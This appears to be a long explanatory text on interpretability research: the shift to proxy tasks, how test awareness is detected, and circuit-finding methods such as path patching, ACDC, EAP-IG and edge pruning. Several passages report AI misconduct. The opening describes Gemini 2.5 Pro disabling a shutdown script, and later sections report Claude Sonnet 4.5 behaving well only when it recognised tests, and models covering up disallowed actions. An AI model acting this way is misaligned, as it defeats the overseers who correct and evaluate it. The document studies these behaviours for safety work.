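Some discoveries need no access to activations, so it makes sense to read a model's transcripts before training a dictionary. Google DeepMind's team studied a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems and learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction to follow first. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

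### Why two large teams changed course

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active latents. The team now considers this a tactical mistake. The scores improved, but it was unclear how a slightly lower error would be useful. The team was also disappointed with the field's progress towards fully reverse-engineering a model, and found that most methods struggled with long chains of reasoning and with models acting as agents.

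The team now grounds each project in a *proxy task*, a measurable problem on current models that stands in for a goal on future ones. For example, if researchers eventually want to uncover the aims of a scheming AI, the proxy task might be to extract a goal that other researchers have trained into a model. The team tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's reasoning. An exploratory project gets about two weeks to show promise. It should end with a prediction about the model's behaviour, not only about its latents. The team gave SAEs a lower priority because the field's investment in them seemed out of proportion to their usefulness, but it still considers them a powerful tool for discovery.

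The post's main example comes from Anthropic. In alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from one pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. This is only one case, but it agrees with the results on small models.

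Anthropic's team announced its own shift a year later, in December 2026, towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey cites the behaviour of recent models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading what a model writes may therefore catch fewer problems than it used to. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

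Such investigations often begin without a named feature, so researchers who turn to practical problems don't always turn to targeted studies. Anthropic's monitors now build on tools that translate activations into text, although Lindsey does not consider these reliable enough to be the main defence. The two teams also differ in how early they want a measurable task. According to Google DeepMind's post, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful during the research. Google DeepMind's team thinks this approach suits a group with good judgement and early access to new models, and is riskier for everyone else.

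### The case for complete explanations

A probe for one kind of misbehaviour can't rule out others, and testing can easily miss rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in ten million uses, a test of a million runs has about a 90% chance of showing no failures. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes how the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, hopes to estimate and reduce the risk of such failures without needing an example of one. Researchers would record structure as training adds it to the model, use this to estimate how often the model would fail, and then train the model to lower the estimate. The recorded structure would have to explain the model's behaviour precisely enough to yield a probability, and Winer presents the approach as a hope for the research, not an existing method.

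A different objection, from a commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is that asking how research will be useful steers people away from deep discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be used for. Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps. Google DeepMind's team accepts that ambitious work might succeed with more time, but wants to judge it by what it achieves on practical tasks.

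The case for complete explanations is stronger if they are achievable, and Cammarata thinks they may be. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job when their positive and negative sides are counted separately, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one job. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) cites a related result from Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%, so an explanation of any one output might need to cover relatively few neurons.

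*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, says that Chris Potts, who also worked on AxBench, considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center is also skeptical, and estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Cammarata and Hilton could both be roughly right, because naming what a neuron responds to is much easier than explaining how thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

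### A worked choice: does the model recognise tests?

If a team suspects that a model behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested, the team should start with a targeted study, because they already know which feature to look for and can easily write examples of it.

The team starts by reading the model's reasoning. If it often includes remarks that a scenario looks artificial, the team can use those transcripts as examples. A lack of such remarks is only weak evidence that the model doesn't detect artificial scenarios, because it may detect them without writing that down.

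Next, the team writes 200 pairs of prompts. Each pair presents the same task, once as a test and once as a real request. Some of the tests should be messy and some of the real requests tidy, or the probe may learn to detect tidiness instead of tests. The team uses the pairs to find a direction, then checks it on benchmarks and conversations from other sources.

The team then subtracts the direction while the model takes the alignment tests. Suppose the model's misbehaviour rises from 0 to 40 in 500 runs, but only to 2 in 500 when the team subtracts random directions of the same length instead. That would be good evidence that awareness of the test had been hiding misbehaviour. The team shouldn't rely on whether the model stops mentioning tests, because in the Sonnet 4.5 work, several vectors stopped the model from mentioning them without bringing out the misbehaviour that other vectors revealed.

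The team should consider switching to an open-ended study in two cases. In the first, a probe has an AUC of 0.95 on held-out pairs but only 0.6 on outside benchmarks, probably because it has learned how the team writes prompts. It is worth trying once more with better pairs, but if that fails too, the model may not represent "this is a test" in the way the team imagined. In the second, the probe works on both, but steering doesn't change the model's behavior, which is still better in tests than in real use. Either the model distinguishes the two situations in some other way, or the steering isn't removing all of its awareness of being tested.

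In either case, the team could run a natural language autoencoder on matched transcripts where the model's behaviour differs, and look for recurring themes. One might be unspoken reasoning about how the answer will be scored, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed in training transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview. Such reasoning can occur without any suspicion of a safety test, so this would be a new hypothesis. The team would then return to a targeted study, using new prompt pairs in which only one prompt implies grading. If two weeks of reading descriptions produce no hypothesis testable in this way, the team should try another approach.

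## How is the circuit behind a chosen behaviour located?

GPT-2 small completes the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the model's behaviour on this task, called *indirect object identification*, to 26 attention heads, which made the task the usual test case for circuit methods.

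Early researchers located circuits mostly by hand. Newer methods automate the search, but someone still has to set it up. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps that earlier circuit studies had in common. Researchers choose a behaviour, with prompts and a metric, decide how finely to divide the model, and then patch repeatedly to remove the parts the behaviour doesn't depend on.

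### Setting up the search

The model must be good at the task. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. It would be a poor choice for most other tasks. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that it answered 6% of simple multiple-choice questions correctly and got almost no additions right. The behaviour should also be narrow, because a vague one is likely to involve several circuits. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects that are each a single token, so that the words line up from prompt to prompt.

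Each prompt then needs a counterfactual. Wang and colleagues used the same sentence with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Emma gave a drink to". The grammar is unchanged, so components that only handle grammar behave as before. If the counterfactual had also repeated a name ("Alice and Tom … Tom gave"), patching between the two prompts would have missed any head that detects the repetition.

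The metric was the logit difference between the two names, which averaged 3.56. The probability of "Mary" is an alternative, but it also rises when a component makes names in general more likely. Some tasks have no single right answer. In the *Greater-Than* task, the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, and the usual metric is the total probability of the years after 41 minus that of the others. The *KL divergence* works for any task. It measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another and is zero when they match.

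Finally, the researcher has to define the graph. In GPT-2 small, the nodes are usually the input, the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the output. Each head reads the residual stream in three ways, to compute *queries*, *keys* and *values*. It compares the current position's query with the keys of the available positions to determine how much information to move from each, and the values carry that information. If we count these as separate inputs and connect every component to all later ones, the graph has 32,491 edges, of which 31,320 go into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output.

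Wang and colleagues divided heads more finely, treating each head at each token position as its own node. A head may contribute to the task at only one word, and this division shows which one. It depends on corresponding words being at the same position in every prompt, which is why the templates matter.

### Corrupting and restoring

Activation patching can run in either direction, as in the earlier example with France and Italy. Suppose on the original prompt, "Mary" has a logit of 15.0 and "John" has 11.4, a difference of 3.6. On the counterfactual prompt, which mentions neither name, both have a logit of 9.0, so the difference is 0.

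If the researcher *corrupts* a head, by replacing its output during the original run with its output from the counterfactual run, the logits might become 14.0 and 11.9. The difference between them has then fallen from 3.6 to 2.1, a drop of 42%.

If the researcher instead *restores* the head by copying its original output into the counterfactual run, the logits might become 9.8 and 8.9. This recovers 0.9 points, or 25%.

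The two percentages need not match. As Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, explain, corrupting a component tests whether it is necessary and restoring it tests whether it is sufficient. The answers can be opposites if two heads, A and B, work together:

| Arrangement | Corrupt A alone | Restore A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 3.6 → 3.6 | 0 → 3.6 |
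| Both heads are needed | 3.6 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

A search that only corrupts single components would miss both heads in the first row, while a search that only restores single components would miss both heads in the second. The first problem occurs in practice. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three heads in GPT-2 small that contribute most directly to the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated.

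### Path patching

Corrupting a head shows how much it matters, but not which later components it matters to. An early head could affect the output directly, or by changing what a later head does. Wang and colleagues separated these effects with *path patching*, which tests the connection from one head, the sender, to a chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the counterfactual, saving all activations.
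2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the counterfactual. Hold every other head at its original output, recompute the MLP blocks, and save what reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more, giving the receiver the saved input and letting everything after it recompute. Measure the change in logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in the second step stops the change from travelling through them. The change can still travel through MLP blocks, so a "direct" connection here means one that passes through no other attention head. The team averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

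They began at the output and worked backwards, using the heads found at each stage as the receivers for the next. In the table below, "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Receiver | Heads found |
|---|---|
| Output | 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which favour "Mary"; 10.7 and 11.10, which work against it |
| Queries of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Values of those four heads | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 |
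| Keys of the same four heads | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 |
| Keys of 5.5 and 6.9 | 2.2, 4.11 |
| Output, with 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 knocked out | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 |

The circuit has 26 attention heads. Roughly, the early heads detect that "John" is repeated, the middle ones steer attention away from it, and the late ones copy the remaining name to the output.

The result depends on several judgements. At each stage, Wang and colleagues had to decide which receivers to follow and whether to patch their queries, keys or values. The eight heads in the last row are those whose effect exceeded 2%, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. They also searched only among attention heads. Knocking out any one MLP block after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them made the model unable to do the task. The model therefore needs more than the 26 heads, and the circuit does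 not explain what the MLP blocks contribute.

### ACDC: testing one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated the third step of their workflow with an algorithm named ACDC, for Automatic Circuit Discovery. It starts from the full graph and prunes:

1. Order the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At the first node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value on the counterfactual prompt.
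3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the pruned graph. If it has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then for every other node.

With $\tau=0.02$, ACDC removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence from 0.10 to 0.11, but keeps one whose removal would raise it from 0.11 to 0.16. It tests each edge on the graph as pruned so far, so if edges A and B can each do the same job, it can remove A but will then keep B. However, many small increases in divergence can add up, and the order of the tests can decide which of two interchangeable edges is kept. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order changed their results.

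On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 were part of the circuit that researchers had found by hand. It was less dependable on two tiny models with known circuits, where it did poorly when patching with counterfactual activations but recovered both circuits perfectly when patching with zeros.

The main obstacle is computing time, because ACDC has to run all the prompts through the model once for every edge. CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, has about 3.9 million edges, roughly 120 times as many as GPT-2 small, and each run takes longer.

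### Edge attribution patching: estimating all edges at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the result of testing each edge instead of running the test. Their method, *edge attribution patching* (EAP), uses the gradient, which measures how fast the metric changes when a number inside the model changes slightly. A single backward pass, the calculation used in training to adjust the weights, gives the gradient for every component's input.

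For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\nabla_v M$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt, $z'_u$ is its output on the counterfactual, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the metric $M$ with respect to the input of $v$. If $z_u=(2,1)$, $z'_u=(0.5,1)$ and the gradient is $(0.4,0.3)$, the score is −1.5 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.3 = −0.6. EAP therefore predicts that corrupting this edge would lower the logit difference by 0.6. The researcher averages each edge's score over many prompt pairs and keeps the edges with the largest average scores in absolute value.

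The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. But it assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate from $z_u$ to $z'_u$, which is often wrong. Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with the results of patching each edge in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and tended to be about twice as large.

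Although EAP only roughly estimates each edge's importance, it recovered manually found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. A rough estimate can be enough because EAP only has to rank the important edges above the others. Agreement with a manual circuit is a weak test, though, since researchers can also miss parts of a circuit.

### Integrated gradients

EAP fails badly when the metric is flat near the original prompt. For example, the metric might rise one-for-one with an activation $z$ until $z$ reaches 2.5 and then stay constant. If $z$ is 5 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, patching lowers the metric by 2.5. But the gradient at 5 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

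*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) fixes this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. At $z=1,2,3,4$ and $5$, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. The estimated change is then −5 × 0.4 = −2, reasonably close to the true −2.5.

One can't write a prompt halfway between two names, but one can blend their token embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter the first layer. If $e$ and $e'$ are the embeddings of the original and counterfactual prompts, the score becomes

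$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v M\Big(e'+\frac{k}{m}(e-e')\Big)$$

This is *EAP with integrated gradients*, or EAP-IG. Hanna and colleagues use $m=5$, so it takes about five times as much compute as EAP, which is still very little. A slower variant blends the activations at each layer instead of the embeddings.

EAP-IG can also use KL divergence as the metric. On the original prompt, the unpatched model's divergence from itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and plain EAP can't score anything. EAP-IG avoids this problem because the gradient is not zero at the blended points. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful to the full model's behaviour as those from EAP.

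To turn the scores into a circuit, Hanna and colleagues start from the output and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that joins the circuit built so far. Taking the top $n$ edges instead can produce fragments that connect to nothing. Researchers also have to decide whether to keep edges that work against the right answer, like those from heads 10.7 and 11.10. Keeping them gives a better picture of what the model does, but the circuit then performs the task less well.

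### Learning which edges to keep

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge as if all the others stayed in place. *Edge Pruning*, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, introduced, chooses the edges together. It gives each edge a *mask* $w_{uv}$ between 0 and 1 and changes the input of every component to

$$\text{input}_v=\sum_u\big(w_{uv}\,z_u+(1-w_{uv})\,z'_u\big)$$

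When the mask $w_{uv}$ is 1, the edge carries its normal signal, and when it is 0, the edge carries the counterfactual one. Training adjusts only the masks, not the model's weights, to minimise the KL divergence from the full model while pushing the number of open edges towards a target. After training, the researcher rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three approaches on the names task, using circuits that left out about 96.6% of the edges and one H100 GPU:

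| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 51 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69, so only Edge Pruning found a useful circuit at this size. Edge Pruning's running time barely grows with the amount of data because the number of training steps stays the same. The table includes plain EAP but not EAP-IG, which would probably have done better.

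Edge Pruning needs a lot of memory. Each component receives its own mixture of signals, so the computer has to store every component's output separately instead of keeping one running sum. For CodeLlama-13B, the researchers used 32 H100 GPUs and found a circuit of 1,041 edges that evaluated true-or-false expressions with 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. Even a circuit this small is hard for a person to interpret, and they examined only a small region of it by hand.

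### Comparing the methods

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because each uses its own prompts, counterfactuals and circuit sizes. *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, standardizes all three. It covers the names task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. It also includes a fifth, specially trained model whose circuit is known.

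Mueller and colleagues have each method produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. One of their two main scores, the *circuit-model distance*, is the average gap between the circuit's faithfulness and the full model's, so lower is better:

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
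| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The masks in this comparison come from a different method, *uniform gradient sampling*, and the benchmark's baselines don't include ACDC. EAP-IG did best on average, but plain EAP did better on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 8B, scoring 0.09 to EAP-IG's 0.14 (lower is better).

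Actually patching every edge did worse on Qwen than estimating the result. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because even perfect scores for single edges don't predict what happens when thousands are removed together.

The other score, the *circuit performance ratio*, is higher for circuits that perform the task well, even if they outperform the full model. On the names task in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scored 1.85 and EAP 1.20. A circuit can score above 1 because it can leave out heads that make the right answer less likely.

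Both averages give little weight to the small circuits that researchers most want to find. Hanna and colleagues aim for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, but sizes up to 2% make up only about 2% of the range the benchmark averages over. A method whose circuits failed completely at sizes up to 2% and were perfect from 5% upwards would have a circuit-model distance of about 0.03, the same as three of the methods in the first column.

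Later work has improved on the benchmark's first results mainly by combining methods. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report on an open competition in which three teams submitted eight methods. One team averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and a learned mask, which raised the performance ratio on the names task with GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43. Starting Edge Pruning from EAP-IG's scores did almost as well, at 2.37. Another team resampled the prompts and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. This gave good circuit-model distances on most tasks but a poor one, 0.45, on multiple-choice questions with Llama.

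No newer method has clearly displaced EAP-IG. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports comparable scores on the benchmark's measures. *IBCircuit* (2026) did better than older methods at recovering the names circuit but worse than ACDC on Greater-Than. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tests a regression-based method on 16 small models with known circuits. The method matched EAP-IG exactly on 11 of them. On average, EAP-IG missed 1.65 true edges per model and added 0.54 false ones, so an edge's absence from a circuit it finds is weaker evidence than an edge's presence.

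*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that includes most of these methods, recommends EAP-IG as the default. EAP-IG is a sensible first pass, but for a circuit small enough to study by hand, a method that considers edges together, such as ACDC or Edge Pruning, is worth running afterwards. Syed and colleagues found that running ACDC on the edges EAP kept worked better than EAP alone.

### Attribution graphs

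The nodes in all of these circuits are model components, so the circuits show where a computation happens but not what information passes along each edge. An *attribution graph* instead uses learned features as its nodes, and describes the model's computation on a single prompt. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in 2025, and Lindsey and colleagues used it to find the intermediate step from Dallas to Texas in the earlier example.

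The features come from a *cross-layer transcoder*, the relative of the sparse autoencoder mentioned earlier. A transcoder reads what enters an MLP block and predicts what will come out, using a small number of active latents. In the cross-layer version, a latent that reads from layer 5 can contribute to the predicted outputs of layer 5 and every later layer. Researchers then build the graph in four steps:

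1. Swap the transcoder's predictions in for the outputs of all the MLP blocks. The result is the *replacement model*.
2. For the chosen prompt, add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each block, and fix the attention weights at the values they had in the original model. This *local replacement model* gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.
3. Calculate how much each active latent contributes to each later one and to the output logits. With attention fixed, these contributions simply add up.
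4. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

The corrections from the second step appear in the graph as *error nodes*. If an MLP block raises a token's logit by 2.0, and two latents account for 1.2 and 0.5 of that, the remaining 0.3 comes from an error node. Nobody knows what an error node represents, so a graph explains little if most of the influence comes from error nodes.

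Fixing the attention weights also means that the graph shows what information the heads moved, but not why they attended where they did. On the names task, that would leave out much of the circuit, since heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 work by changing where later heads attend.

Researchers outside Anthropic can make these graphs with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library released in 2025. It works with existing transcoders for open models such as Gemma 2 2B, and lets users check a graph by intervening on its latents.

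Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests the method on a circuit that researchers had already studied. Hanna and two colleagues had studied the Greater-Than task and found MLP neurons in GPT-2 small that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents on the same model and built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

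The graph had the expected overall shape, with many latents leading from the "11" to the final position. The team took the 16 most influential latents for each of the ten likeliest answers, then measured how each latent affected every possible end year as the starting year varied. Many promoted large numbers. Unexpectedly, some responded to whether a number was odd or even.

But these latents didn't behave like the neurons from the earlier study. The most influential one for the answer "18" promoted years above about 60 regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another was active only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and promoted years from about 10 to 30. Goodfire suspects that similar latents cover other ranges. If so, a graph for a war that began in 1780 might contain quite different latents, and researchers would need graphs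 for many starting years before claiming to have found the general mechanism.

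## How is the role of each part of a circuit worked out, and can AI agents do it?

Locating a circuit gives researchers a list of components and connections, but not an account of what each component does. To work that out, they usually repeat four steps for each one:

1. Observe the component. For an attention head, this means checking where it attends and which tokens its output promotes.
2. Propose a role that would explain the observations.
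3. Predict what an intervention should do if the component has that role, and what it should do if a rival proposal is right.
4. Run the intervention. If the prediction fails, propose another role and start again.

The last two steps matter because several roles usually fit the same observations.

### Head 9.9

Path patching showed that head 9.9 in GPT-2 small directly pushes the model towards "Mary" on the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", but not how it does so. Wang and colleagues studied this head together with heads 9.6 and 10.0, which have the same effect, and reported most of their results for the three as a group.

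A head's attention adds up to 1 across the tokens available to it. At the final word, "to", these heads put an average of 0.59 on the right name. The team therefore proposed that the heads attend to the right name and copy whatever they attend to, and called them *name movers*.

If that is correct, a head that attends more to a name should also raise that name's logit more. The team measured the effect on the logit by projecting the head's output onto the vocabulary. Over 500 prompts, the correlation between attention and this effect was above 0.81. The relationship held for "John" as well as "Mary", so a head that attends to the wrong name promotes that name. The choice between the names must therefore happen before the copying.

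A correlation can have other causes, so the team also tested the copying from the heads' weights. Two of a head's matrices, multiplied together as $W_{OV}$, determine what it writes when it attends to a token. The team took the activation $x$ at a name, just after the first MLP block, and calculated

$$\text{logits}=W_U\,\text{norm}(W_{OV}\,x)$$

as if the head were attending to that name and nothing else. The *copy score* is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name came out among the five highest logits. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%.

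Wang and colleagues also intervened while the model was running, which neither test does. They altered the signals from four earlier heads that direct the name movers' attention. If the name movers copy whatever they attend to, redirecting their attention to "John" should make the model answer "John". It did, and the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, nearly the same size with the opposite sign.

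As described earlier, other heads compensated when the team removed all three name movers, so the model's answers held up better than expected. The team traced this to eight *backup name movers* and added them to the circuit.

### Does it copy names, or anything?

Wang and colleagues calculated the copy score only on names. A head that copies names and a head that copies any token would both score above 95%, so more evidence is needed to choose between them. Several tests would help:

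| Test | If the head copies only names | If it copies any token it attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Copy score on nouns, numbers and punctuation | Low | About as high as for names |
| Fix the head's attention on "store" | Logit of "store" barely changes | Logit of "store" rises |
| A task whose answer is a colour | Head contributes little | Head promotes the colour if it attends to it |

The last test can use an existing task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares the names task with one where the model must copy the right option from a list of coloured objects.

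Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again, so the model could predict each token in the second half by copying. Most of the name movers and their backups promoted the correct next token, although few of these tokens can have been names. This suggests that these heads copy tokens in general, not just names. The result isn't conclusive for head 9.9, because the team described the group as a whole, and a head can promote the next token without having attended to it.

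The two proposals also fail to separate where a head attends from what it writes. Head 9.9 might be able to copy anything but attend mostly to names, in which case "name mover" would accurately describe its role in this task but understate what it can do.

### The other heads

The same cycle gave Wang and colleagues a role for each of the 26 heads:

| Role | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
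| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
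| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over if the name movers are missing |

Some of these labels are more certain than others. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurrier attention patterns than the rest of their groups, and the team calls them "fuzzy". Only four of the eight backups closely resemble the name movers.

The S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject", here John) had the most revealing test. They could be sending the name movers either of two messages: avoid the name "John", or avoid the position where "John" first appeared. In ordinary prompts, both messages have the same effect. The team separated them by patching in the heads' outputs from altered prompts. For example, if the altered prompt begins "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", the repeated name is still "John", but its first appearance is now where "Mary" stands in the original.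 The table gives the logit difference after each patch:

| | Correct position | Wrong position |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Wrong name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results are close to $2.31P+0.99T$, where $P$ is 1 if the position is correct and −1 if it is wrong, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 for a correct, unrelated or wrong name. The heads therefore pass on information about both the position and the name, and position has more than twice as much effect.

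This also changed the team's view of the induction heads. In the "Mr Dursley" example, induction heads predict the next token by copying it. Here, their output gives the S-inhibition heads the position of the first "John". So even a well-understood kind of head may have a different role on another task.

One can test the whole account without examining the model's internals. If GPT-2 rules out "John" because it is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should make the model choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. They also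 did not have time for some checks, such as whether the duplicate-token heads' weights make them attend to matching tokens.

### An agent that explains circuits

Working out what each component of a circuit does takes experts a long time, and much of the work is routine. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to do it. They gave the agent six circuits that other researchers had already located and explained, with 143 components in total. The six included the names circuit in GPT-2 small and a circuit in LLaMA-7B that tracks which object is in which box.

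The agent studied one component at a time. It could look at attention patterns, apply the logit lens, patch activations and write its own prompts. In each round, it read the latest results, listed several hypotheses and chose experiments to distinguish between them. For example, it tested a head in the names circuit with prompts about a company and a client to see whether the head's behavior depended on human names. Across all runs, it made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then grouped components with similar roles.

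For comparison, Haklay and colleagues gave the same model a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in a single pass. GPT-5 judged both systems by how well their explanations matched the published ones. Both did fairly well, though neither consistently matched the human experts. The agent did about as well as the single prompt, so its extra experiments apparently helped very little.

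The scoring may partly explain this result. GPT-5 only had to pick the published role closest to each explanation, and three of the six circuits have just two or three roles, so a vague explanation can score as well as a precise one. The agent also tested its explanations on new prompts, which the single-prompt method could not do, but this didn't count toward the score.

### Why matching published answers can mislead

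Haklay and colleagues found that some published answers were doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia 160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When the team checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks if it were scored against the published label.

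Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. When the team asked it about the names circuit, it listed the types of head, their roles and many of the correct head numbers without running any experiments. In one explanation of head 9.9, it used the phrase "name mover", which comes from the original paper. Most explanations contained no such sign of memorisation, and Claude never mentioned recognising the task. GPT-5, the judge, also appeared to have prior knowledge of the circuit.

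Even without remembering a paper, a model can sometimes guess the answer from the task. Claude guessed an algorithm for the box-tracking task that was close to the published one. A head in a circuit for completing acronyms is likely to have something to do with initial letters, so a model can guess correctly before running any experiments.

The team tested how much the agent relied on evidence by mixing its experimental results on the names task with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy dropped sharply once the shuffled values made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone can't explain the scores. Below that level, accuracy barely fell, perhaps because Claude was falling back on memory or because the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

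### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads have the same role, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The team swapped the weights that determine where each head attends (KQ) and, separately, those that determine what it writes (OV). The distance between two heads is

$$d(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\Big)$$

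where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a swap changes the predicted probabilities. It is zero if nothing changes.

A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. The *silhouette score* of one head is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. If $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The team averaged these scores over each circuit:

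| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
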